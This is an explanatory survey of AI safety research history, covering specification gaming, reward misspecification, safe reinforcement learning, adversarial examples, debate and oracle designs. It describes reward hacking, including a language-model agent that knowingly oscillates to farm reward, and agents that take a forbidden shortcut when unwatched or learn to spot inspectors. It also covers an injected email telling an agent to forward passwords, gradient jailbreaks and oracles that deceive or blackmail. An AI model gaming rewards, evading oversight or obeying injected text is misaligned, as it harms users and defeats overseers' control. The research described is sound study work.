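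The lists overrepresent funny or striking cases, because those are the ones people submit. Lehman and colleagues called their own collection a "greatest hits". The lists also miss most failures, because researchers fix the problem and report only the experiment that worked. Lehman and colleagues, a group of more than 50 researchers, believed that a mismatch between the intended goal and the fitness function was probably the most common way in which evolutionary search surprised its users. This was their informed opinion rather than a measurement, and they suggested a survey to find out how often such surprises occur.

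### Ordinary bugs or a general problem

A skeptic can accept every case on the list and still regard them all as ordinary bugs that designers noticed and fixed. In one experiment, neural networks meant to learn which foods were poisonous instead learned that food and poison always alternated, and the researchers solved this by shuffling the order. GenProg's users closed its loopholes and eventually got working repairs. For researchers who only want to compare algorithms, exploiting a bug in an Atari game may count as success. An evolutionary method raised the record on the game Q*bert from about 24,000 points to nearly a million by triggering a bug that the game's original developers had not known about.

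Krakovna and colleagues replied that the bug is a symptom of a broader problem. They argued that designers make assumptions without noticing them, and that an optimizer can exploit any that are false. Real environments have no simulator bugs, but a traffic management system might find a security hole in the road network's software that the system's designers had assumed did not exist. Like Taylor and colleagues in 2016, they expected better algorithms to make the problem worse.

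Most fixes worked, but some only exposed another loophole. When physicists asked William Punch to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, his program placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model, the program found another arrangement that violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Fixing a failure also depends on someone noticing it in time. Feldt became suspicious because his results were too good, and he might have missed a failure that looked like a moderate success. The skeptic is right about simulations, where mistakes do little harm and the designer can try again, but the argument is weaker for systems whose first serious failure would do real damage.

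### Attempts to measure it

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used experiments to test the claim that better algorithms make specification gaming worse, which a list of examples cannot do. They trained RL agents on nine deliberately flawed reward functions in four environments: traffic control, the response to Covid-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the size of the agents' networks by factors of 100 to 10,000 and compared the reward each agent was trained on with the "true" reward.

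For five of the nine flawed rewards, larger networks led to a lower true reward. In four of those cases the drop was sudden, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In one traffic task, the designer wants short journeys but rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slowed the others slightly, while large networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. With ten cars on the highway and one waiting to join, the average speed is 20 meters per second if the car merges and all eleven drive at 20. If it stops and the other ten drive at 25, the average rises to 22.7, even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

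In most cases the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated, even in agents that exploited the flaw. A designer who compared the two would have thought the flawed reward was a good measure. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent, but every detector they reported did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tests.

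The result is good evidence that an agent's ability can turn a harmless flaw into a serious one. But Pan and colleagues wrote the flaws themselves, so five out of nine is not the rate at which reward functions fail in practice. Some of the failures also depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, which they were trained to do. They counted as failures because they used more insulin and the true reward was the cost of treatment. An emergency visit was priced at $1,350 and insulin at $0.32 a unit, so one visit cost as much as about 4,200 units. Many patients would accept a higher bill for a lower risk. In the Covid-19 task, larger agents kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early, but lost true reward because early restrictions are unpopular.

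Shihab (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, used automatic detectors on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. About 78 percent of the episodes the detectors flagged were real cases of reward hacking, and the detectors caught about 82 percent of the real cases. The false flags and missed cases nearly cancel, so the number of flagged episodes would be only about 4 percent higher than the number of real cases. Any rate calculated from these episodes would also depend on which environments the researcher included.

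Researchers now count cases of specification gaming in language models too. *EvilGenie* (2025) measures how often coding agents cheat on a fixed set of programming problems, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) uses text games with known loopholes.

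## What separated this work from ordinary reinforcement learning research

RL researchers had studied dangerous behavior long before safety researchers trained their first agents. García and Fernández reviewed the subject in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), ten months before the 2016 agenda appeared. They defined safe RL as learning a policy with a high expected return while ensuring reasonable performance or respecting safety constraints during learning, deployment or both.

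Many of the dangers that ordinary reinforcement learning researchers studied involved expensive machines that could damage themselves. In a 2009 competition, a simulated helicopter received a very low score if it crashed, so an entry had to avoid crashing to win. Safety researchers were more worried about cases where an agent scores higher by doing harm, as when DeepMind's gridworld agent pushed a box into a corner to save two steps.

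### What safe reinforcement learning already covered

One family of methods changes what the agent maximizes, because a policy with a high average return can still lead to rare disasters. In an example from García and Fernández, one policy earns 311 points on average but can earn as little as 44, while another always earns 310, leaving aside a small bonus that both receive. An ordinary RL agent prefers the first policy, and an agent that maximizes its worst possible result prefers the second. But in one test near a simulated cliff, a worst-case agent was so pessimistic that its caution could do more harm than good.

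Robust control applies the same idea to a designer who is unsure how the environment works. RL researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the possible states, the available actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward function. A robust agent considers a set $P$ of possible transition probabilities and picks the policy that does best under the worst of them:

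$$\max_\pi \min_{p \in P} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}[R]$$

The cautious robot that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested on maps with lava solved a similar problem, but its uncertainty was about the reward. With $W$ as a set of plausible reward weights, it looked for

$$\max_\pi \min_{w \in W} \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_w]$$

A robot that is robust to uncertain dynamics can allow for a floor that is more slippery than expected. But if its reward function has no term for lava, it will still drive through lava, even if it predicts its path accurately. Safety researchers used familiar mathematics, but they also considered that the designer's stated objective might be wrong.

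Constrained RL was also well established. García and Fernández describe a tax collection system in New York State that used RL under legal, business and resource constraints. They list three drawbacks of constrained methods: the designer may set the limit too high or too low, the constraint may not prevent a fatal accident in the short term, and many versions treat a low or variable return as the danger, which does not suit most risky tasks. OpenAI's Safety Gym later adopted this approach. But a constraint could not have protected the box in DeepMind's grid, because nobody had told the agent that moving it was undesirable.

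The closest precursor to the work on side effects was a method by Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel, which restricted an agent to states from which it could return to its starting state with a chosen probability. Safety researchers developed this idea, but the original method would not have solved their problem. An agent required to be certain of returning could never move the box in DeepMind's grid, a difficulty that relative reachability removed.

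Safe exploration was the clearest case of overlap. García and Fernández explained that an agent exploring at random must visit a dangerous state to learn that it is dangerous, so avoiding every accident requires outside knowledge, such as demonstrations or a teacher's advice. Leike and colleagues supplied such knowledge in their island grid and cited constrained algorithms that might have used it, but neither agent they tested could use it. They added little to the problem, though they had seen little work on it with deep RL.

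### Learning goals from people before 2017

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inverse RL in 2000, and Abbeel and Ng later used demonstrations to teach helicopter control, a skill that was hard to program. Safety research at Berkeley was partly a continuation of this work. Russell and Abbeel both co-wrote the later papers on cooperative inverse RL and the off-switch game, which also addressed what a robot should do while it is still unsure what a person wants, including whether it should let the person switch it off.

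Ng and Russell had also worked with Daishi Harada on reward shaping in 1999. Their result about potential-based rewards, which explains why the simulated bicycle rode in circles, also explains the loophole in DeepMind's boat grid. With a potential-based reward, moving back and forth over an arrow would earn nothing. But a full lap would earn nothing either, because it ends where it began, unless the agent's state also recorded how far it had traveled around the track. The designer can use the theorem to find the flaw in the reward function, but still has to specify that the goal is to complete laps.

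Earlier agents had also learned from human judgments. In TAMER, a 2009 system that Zhang and colleagues describe, a person watches an agent and rates its actions as good, neutral or bad. The agent learns to predict the ratings and chooses the action with the highest prediction. By 2012 researchers were learning policies from preferences between behaviors, and by 2014 they were learning reward functions from such preferences. Christiano and colleagues' contribution in 2017 was to make this work with deep networks.

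Some other researchers paid closer attention to how people give feedback. COACH, a 2017 method, was based on the assumption that people judge an action relative to how well the agent currently behaves. A trainer might praise a beginner for turning towards the goal but say nothing when an expert does the same. A system that treats both responses as measures of one fixed reward will wrongly lower the value it assigns to turning towards the goal. Many of Christiano and colleagues' tests could not reveal this mistake because they used a program in place of human judges.

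### Assumptions the gridworlds broke

Leike and colleagues wrote that they had deliberately broken some of the usual assumptions of RL to show the limits of the theory. The most controversial change was to judge agents in the gridworlds by a performance function they could not observe, which allowed for the possibility that the stated objective was wrong. In an ordinary MDP, the reward function defines success, so an agent that collects the maximum reward has solved the task.

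RL theory also normally keeps the agent and its environment separate. The environment sends observations and rewards but cannot alter the program that chooses the actions. A real agent runs on a computer that is part of the world, so its actions might change its own software. Earlier theorists had studied agents that modify themselves with predictable results, but Leike and colleagues found that researchers had mostly not studied agents that must discover the results by acting. Their whisky grid covered only a small part of this problem, since drinking changes only how often the agent moves at random. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a harder version, in which an agent can change how it learns. A guarantee about its present policy then does not cover the policies it learns after the change.

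Interruption meant that someone else sometimes chose the agent's actions, so its experience did not always follow from its own choices. Orseau and Armstrong's argument about Q-learning relied on the algorithm's ability to learn about one policy while following another. Researchers already valued this ability because it let an agent learn from varied experience. The new question was whether it also removed the agent's reason to avoid or seek interruption.

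The absent supervisor problem had the least precedent, and Leike and colleagues found no technical work on it for RL agents. In an MDP, the supervisor's presence is part of the state, and an agent should behave differently in different states if that earns more reward. Leike and colleagues suggested penalizing the mutual information between the agent's actions and the supervisor's presence. This is one bit if the supervisor is there half the time and the agent takes the shortcut only when unwatched, and zero if the agent always takes the same route.

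Safety researchers also suggested random inspections, following Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates always feel watched. Suppose the shortcut saves 4 points and an inspector who sees the agent take it subtracts 30. If the agent cannot tell when an inspector is present, inspecting more than about 13 percent of episodes means that taking the shortcut lowers its expected score. But an agent that learns to detect inspectors can resume taking the shortcut when none are present.

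Safety researchers therefore wanted methods that would keep working for far more capable agents. This was their most distinctive demand and the hardest to check, because nobody can yet test a method on an agent far more capable than any in existence. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* applies this standard to a common safeguard, a penalty that keeps an RL agent's behavior close to that of a trusted model. It describes all leading language models as RL agents with this safeguard, and argues that the penalty becomes unreliable for an advanced agent if the trusted model is a Bayesian predictor.

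### Whether the problems only had new names

A critic could say that safety researchers renamed known problems and presented them as discoveries, and this is largely fair for much of the robustness work. Distributional shift, adversaries and safe exploration all had established literatures, which Leike and colleagues cited. They also acknowledged that most of their eight problems had already been discussed elsewhere.

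The criticism that this work gave old methods new names applies less well to the absent supervisor and to objectives that omit something important. RL researchers could describe parts of these problems with existing methods, but they usually took the reward function as given and tried to maximize it. The hidden performance function changed what counted as success, which a new name alone would not have done.

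The two literatures later overlapped. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* counts DeepMind's gridworlds among the benchmarks for safe RL, and one of its definitions of a safe agent is an agent that obeys human desires.

### Whether safety work mainly improved capabilities

A different criticism is that safety researchers made agents more capable and called this safety research. Reward learning is the best example. Zhang and colleagues present human guidance mainly as a way to speed up learning and to teach tasks that people cannot demonstrate. On the driving game Enduro, agents trained this way even outperformed agents trained on the real score. Work on robustness is open to the same criticism.

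Leike and colleagues advised giving priority to specification problems, which agents do not solve by getting better at collecting reward. This distinguishes safety work from ordinary reinforcement learning research more usefully than the argument that an agent that cannot learn what people want will not be safe in a complicated task. That argument is true, but it could justify almost any research that makes agents better at learning.

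The criticism is weakest for safety methods that lower the reward the agent collects. The side-effect penalty in SafeLife did this, and accepting interruption can too. A company that only wanted higher scores would have little reason to develop either method. Safety researchers did advance reward learning, which others wanted for its performance, but perhaps not by much, since another group had extended TAMER to deep networks by 2018.

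### Are the failures of today's agents old RL problems?

*AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a 2026 position paper, extends the argument about old problems to AI agents built on language models. It appeared at AIWILD, a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), according to researcher tabitha edith lee's profile page at Mila. The paper argues that these agents, like those in RL, pursue long-term objectives through actions with delayed consequences, and use observations and feedback on their progress to choose what to do next. It concludes that their current failures are instances of problems that RL researchers formalized decades ago, and that the RL safety literature has principled tools for diagnosing and addressing them.

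A recent experiment with DeepMind's boat grid supports the diagnosis. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the old gridworlds into text and had language models play them without further training. In one run, after step 36, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two cells, repeatedly collecting the reward for the same arrow. It wrote in its reasoning that it had been oscillating, but it continued. Each pair of moves earns 3 points for the arrow and loses 2 for the steps, so the agent gains a point without making progress. The 1999 work on reward shaping explains this loophole.

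Confusion about the task may explain part of the failure, because the prompts left out the objective and the reward rules. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its average hidden score rose from about −9 to 22. A version of the model that reasons at length scored 48 without being told the goal.

The experiment gives less support to the claim about tools. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller language models on the grids with RL. The reward visible to the models went up, but their hidden scores did not improve and sometimes got worse. More precise credit for individual actions, prompts to explore and a bonus for varied behavior did not solve the problem. But these are general RL techniques, and a corrected reward function or an explicit constraint might have worked better.

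The same label can also cover different failures. In the absent-supervisor grid, the 2017 agents learned to take the shortcut through the forbidden cell only when the supervisor was absent, but the language models took it whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini's visible reward exceeded its hidden score by 14.7 points on average, close to the 15 expected from an agent that always crosses the cell, since the 30-point penalty is invisible in half the episodes. This result is not evidence that the language models behave worse when unsupervised. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) traces its categories for agent safety to DeepMind's RL research, yet its test for scalable oversight and absent supervisors uses GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

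Indirect prompt injection does not fit the position paper's claim well. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize her email, and one message contains an instruction to forward her passwords to a stranger. The agent may obey it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that language models with web access already faced such attacks, but that agents take in untrusted data from many sources and can immediately act on it with their tools.

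In a standard MDP, the reward function sets the goal and an observation only describes the situation. A language-model agent receives both its user's instructions and a stranger's email as text, and it must work out which text has the authority to give it a task. The MDP doesn't represent that distinction. An RL researcher could describe the email as a hostile observation and subtract reward whenever the agent obeys it, and researchers had already studied adversarial inputs to RL agents by 2017. But almost any interaction can be written as an RL problem, even image classification, so that description alone proves little. RL training may make an agent better at ignoring hostile instructions, but someone first has to decide whose instructions count. Access controls can limit the damage when the agent gets it wrong.

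## Image classifiers studied in the same years, 2013 to 2019

By 2013 researchers were already studying inputs that make neural networks fail, using image classifiers. Deep RL agents were therefore the first neural networks in AI safety only if work done for reasons other than safety doesn't count. Even then the claim is doubtful, because Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2016 agenda, was working on Google's DeepDream project in 2015, making pictures of what image networks detect.

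### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that a classifier recognized and looked for tiny changes that would make it give a chosen wrong answer. For a photograph $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they searched for a change $r$ that minimizes

$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x+r,\, l)$$

The loss is low when the network outputs $l$, and $c$ sets how much the size of the change matters. In one set of photographs, including a school bus and a white dog, the network classified every altered version as an ostrich, though people could hardly see a difference. The average change was 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

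Small changes designed to fool an image classifier are far more effective than random noise. Szegedy and colleagues found that designed changes of about 0.06 made a small network misread every handwritten digit, while random noise 16 times as strong left 51 percent of digits correctly classified. The altered images also fooled networks that had not been used to make them. A smaller network misread 20 percent of the digits designed to fool another network, but made no errors on digits with stronger random noise.

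Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step. Training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to lower its error $J$ on the correct label $y$. An attacker can leave the weights alone and adjust the picture to raise the error:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the effect of each pixel value on the error. The attacker keeps only its sign and moves every value up or down by the same small amount $\epsilon$. In the best-known example, $\epsilon$ is 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record. According to HdM Stuttgart's *Adversarial machine learning and its dangers*, the network classified the original photograph as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence and the altered one as a gibbon with 99.3 percent.

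Goodfellow and colleagues explained this as the sum of many small effects. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of a picture's 150,528 color values by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If every value moves by 0.007 in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by only about 0.03.

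Researchers trained a digit classifier on both normal and altered images. Its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, but its average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4 percent.

### Who studied them for safety

The early papers on adversarial examples aimed to understand neural networks. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) recalled that much of this work had "no security motivation attached". Later papers claimed to make systems more secure, but Gilmer and colleagues doubted many of these claims. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can simply knock the sign over. Attackers had also defeated more than 18 published defenses. The best defense for handwritten digits was designed to withstand small changes to any pixel, but it failed every time when Gilmer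 and colleagues made large changes to the background alone.

In February 2017, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) described adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem that researchers could address in the short term. OpenAI acknowledged that people usually associated AI safety with controlling RL agents much more intelligent than humans, but argued that even simple algorithms already behaved in ways nobody intended. That May, Krakovna (2017) reported on the new attacks for the Future of Life Institute in *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017* and worried that they could stop self-driving cars from recognizing pedestrians.

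Most of the research came from outside the AI safety community. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) grouped papers by their citations and found one group of 4,406 that dealt almost exclusively with adversarial examples. The safety community was small and can have written only a fraction of them. Its members took up a subject that other researchers had started, much as they did with safe exploration in RL.

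### Unfamiliar and damaged images

Classifiers also fail when nobody is attacking them. Distributional shift was on the 2016 agenda, and Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel cited the agenda that October when they proposed a simple way to detect unfamiliar inputs. A classifier gives each label $k$ a score $z_k$ and converts the scores to probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest probability as a measure of familiarity:

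$$s(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Class scores of 5, 1 and 0 give a top softmax probability of 0.98, while scores of 2, 1 and 1 give 0.58. A system with a threshold of 0.9 would accept the first answer and refer the second to a person. These probabilities were often too high, but they still tended to be higher for correct answers than for mistakes or unfamiliar inputs. The method can't catch an error that has a high probability, so it would have accepted the label "gibbon" for the altered panda photo. In 2018 Hendrycks and two other colleagues improved detection by training networks to assign low confidence to a large collection of unrelated examples.

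In 2019 Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C, a set of test photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and compression, at five levels of severity. For each kind of damage $c$, they added up a network's error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the levels $s$ and divided by the total for AlexNet, the 2012 network:

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

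If a network's error rates at five levels of blur are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent, they add up to 250. If AlexNet's add up to 400, the network's score is 250/400, or 62.5 percent. Newer networks scored better than AlexNet mostly because they made fewer errors on all photographs, damaged or not. Damage raised their error rates by about as much as it raised AlexNet's.

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 kinds of damage, so that the test would measure how networks handle unfamiliar damage. Gilmer and colleagues had recommended the same principle for attacks.

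### What image networks detect

Olah studied what goes on inside image classifiers. With two colleagues at Google, he published *Feature Visualization* (2017), which explains how to create a picture that strongly activates a chosen neuron, one of the network's small computing units. The method starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase

$$a_i(x) - \lambda\, R(x)$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the activity of neuron $i$, $R$ penalizes unnatural pictures, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the result is mostly meaningless noise that excites the neuron, a close relative of an adversarial example. Penalizing fine-grained patterns helps, as does shifting or rotating the picture slightly at each step.

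The pictures showed edges in the early layers of a network called GoogLeNet and more complicated things in later layers, such as buttons, patches of cloth and buildings. But a single picture could be misleading. One neuron seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads, but when the researchers generated several varied pictures for it, some showed no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mainly to fur. It also responded to a spoon with a similar color and texture. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars.

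Knowing what a neuron detects does not explain how the network uses that neuron. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) began to connect pictures of what neurons detect with the network's decisions. Olah had moved to OpenAI by the time he, Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In* (2020). It presented three claims as speculative: networks consist of understandable features, the weights between features form understandable "circuits", and similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

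Their best evidence concerned neurons that detect curves. Images optimized to activate these neurons contained curves, as did the photographs that activated them most. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle began responding. They also found a method for detecting curves in the weights. When they set the weights by hand to follow that method, the new neurons behaved much like the originals.

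This is strong evidence about curves, but a curve detector is a simple part of a large network. Neurons with several unrelated meanings are harder to study. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Olah and colleagues suspected that networks spread features across neurons so that they can represent more features.

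Olah's work is a clear exception to the safety researchers' preference for RL, since he spent years on a network that sorts photographs.

### A debate about handwritten digits

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to supervise systems whose work people cannot check. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The systems learn through self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

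Suppose one debater says how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge can't count them, so the debater must also say how many fall in each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of those figures is false too, and the opponent points to it. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after about 30 halvings they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that perfect debaters could use this method to settle any problem in PSPACE before a judge with limited computing time. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof doesn't cover whether people are good enough judges.

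"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proposed debates in ordinary language, but dialogue systems were still too weak, so its experiment used MNIST's handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognize digits from four or six randomly chosen pixels. Both debaters saw the whole digit. One argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which then chose the answer it scored higher. In a version that was easier for the liar, the liar did not have to commit to one wrong answer and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit.

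| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, liar not committed | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment matters because the honest debater can choose different pixels to refute different lies. In the last column, the honest debater won only if it beat all nine wrong digits in separate games. Most of the successful lies involved 8s and 9s. The debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater could not point to the blank space that distinguishes a 5 from an 8.

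The result supports the idea that a weak judge can learn more from opposing debaters than from random evidence. But no person judged these debates, and the debaters were search programs, not trained networks, and had full access to the judge. The debaters also could not lie about a pixel, whereas people can rarely check every fact in an argument so easily. Kovařík later used debate to train an image classifier, according to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019).

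Christiano and Amodei had trained RL agents from human judgments a year earlier. They chose images this time because images allowed a simple test of an idea about language.

### From classifiers to agents

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), by Sandy Huang and colleagues, applied adversarial attacks, already studied in image classifiers, to reinforcement learning agents. They made small changes to the screens that agents saw in four Atari games. Agents trained with each of three algorithms did worse, and those trained with DeepMind's DQN were the most vulnerable. In Pong, a change too subtle for a person to notice could make an agent move its paddle down when it should have moved up. Changes designed for one agent also disrupted others trained on the same game. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) found such changes about ten times as effective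 as random noise.

These attacks require an attacker who can edit what an agent sees. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Adam Gleave and colleagues at Berkeley studied attackers without that ability. They took simulated humanoid robots that had learned two-player games, stopped their training, and used RL to train opponents against them. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The new blocker won by collapsing on the ground in a strange position, after which the runner often fell over too. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner did much better, so the blocker had been winning by confusing it.

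Researchers applied interpretability methods to agents later. In 2020 Jacob Hilton, Olah and others at OpenAI examined an agent that played CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. They found features for coins, enemies and buzzsaws. When they edited the weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws, it ran into them more often. Agents trained on fewer levels had features that were harder to understand. In both robustness and interpretability, researchers had developed the methods on classifiers and then applied them to RL agents.

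### Which methods carried over to language models

Hendrycks and colleagues made robustness and monitoring two of the four main headings in their 2021 agenda. Attackers soon adapted the gradient method to text. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixel values can, so in 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used gradients to suggest replacements and then tested them. The resulting text made chatbots answer requests they would normally refuse, and it often worked on models that weren't used to design it. Defenses remain weak. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and others defeated 12 recent defenses, most of them in over 90 percent of attempts.

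Researchers also went on to study circuits in language models. In 2025 a team at Anthropic, Olah's next employer, traced some of the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its answers. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Debate produced mixed results at first. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer questions about stories. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested longer debates between people on the same collection of questions and found that judges became more accurate. These judges could question the debaters but could not read the story, whereas the earlier judges could read it for a limited time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained language models to debate and found that language-model judges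 also became more accurate. As with the digits, the debaters knew something the judge did not. It is harder to supervise a system that has the same information as its judge but reasons better.

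## How safety writing treated predictive models before 2020

The debaters in OpenAI's digit experiment only answered a question, as an image classifier does. Safety writers had long argued about whether a far more capable AI would be safe if it could only answer questions. They had almost no experimental evidence, and most of them imagined a system very unlike a language model.

### Oracles and tools

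Safety researchers called a system that only made predictions an oracle. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous. Answers also affect the world, so an oracle seeking more control could try to deceive, bribe or blackmail the people who read them.

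Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that this was still an agent, only a confined one. In 2012 he published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of MIRI, which was then called the Singularity Institute, and proposed an alternative he called a tool. His example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to take or ignore.

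Karnofsky described agents and tools as programs that work in two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. The quantity governs only the calculation, so he saw no reason for the display to deceive anyone. *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, describes a tool that is asked to prevent human suffering. The tool lists two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases and make people immortal, and a person who reads the list can reject the first.

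He had answers to the usual objections. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting it. If a tool could improve its own design, programmers could let it do so for a set number of rounds and end up with a better tool. People might still build agents to gain power over their rivals, but he doubted that they would bother with a theory of safe goals, and he thought the right response to them would be security measures.

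Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI pointed out in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and that a program facing harder problems would have to search far more selectively. Its plans would then depend on how it searched for them as well as how it scored them. Researchers needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A tool that outdid people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code.

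Yudkowsky's stronger argument concerned how a program would display its results. A chess program's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, and a biologist might be unable to check why a proposed DNA sequence should cure cancer. Designers would therefore want explanations that people can understand, and the program would have to choose among them. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that he will certainly die soon. The patient then kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

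Karnofsky was right about Google Maps, because a driver can easily judge a route, but Yudkowsky was right that the display matters once people can no longer judge the plan. Yudkowsky's example, however, requires a program that picks its words for their effect on the reader, which Karnofsky's definition rules out. They disagreed about whether a program could explain difficult plans well without picking its words that way. Neither considered a program that writes an explanation simply because a person would probably have written it, which is roughly how a language model works after its first stage of training.

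### The argument that tools become agents

Even if tool AIs were safe, people might not keep using them. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, gave two reasons in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016.

The first reason is economic. Suppose a trading program takes one second to suggest a trade and a person takes another second to approve it. If the person stays, making the program infinitely fast only halves the total time. Once the program needs just a hundredth of a second, removing the person makes each trade about 100 times faster. The faster the program gets, the greater the speedup from removing the person. Customers also want the result itself, such as arriving at a destination rather than getting directions to it.

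Gwern's second reason was that systems learn better if they can act. For example, a classifier with 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat should select more photographs of cats to learn from. AlphaGo became superhuman only once it learned from its own games. Gwern also offered a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, because it can always choose to only answer. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless.

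The economic argument has held up well, since developers have turned language models into agents that use software for their customers. The argument about learning held up less well at first. Gwern expected that more data would not help a tool much, because the new data would resemble the old. OpenAI then made GPT-2 and GPT-3 far more capable by training larger networks on more text, without letting them act. In a later note to the essay, Gwern wrote that he had regarded the danger of agent-like planning inside a tool as mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents just by predicting text.

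Anyone who accepted the economic argument had a reason to study agents even if the first general AI turned out to be a predictor. This reason to work on RL did not depend on the theory of utility maximizers, but it is unclear how many safety researchers it persuaded.

### Predictions that change what they predict

An oracle can cause harm without trying to escape. Suppose it must announce whether a bank will fail. If it announces failure, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails 99 percent of the time. If it announces survival, the bank survives 90 percent of the time. An oracle whose only goal is accuracy will announce failure, because that prediction is more likely to come true. In 2012, a commenter on Karnofsky's critique feared that an oracle would issue such self-fulfilling prophecies "without regard for human values". Another commenter replied that an oracle whose goal covered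 only its current question would have no reason to influence later ones. That is true, but the oracle in the bank example can cause harm while answering a single question.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a remedy called the counterfactual oracle. A random event, which they call an erasure, occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases, people shut the oracle down with no reward and only then read its answer. The reward is

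$$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the quantity in question, $o$ is the oracle's answer, and $S$ is a scoring rule that pays best, on average, for an honest estimate. One such rule is $-(F-o)^2$. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, its estimate of what would happen if nobody ever read it. Manipulating people cannot raise its reward.

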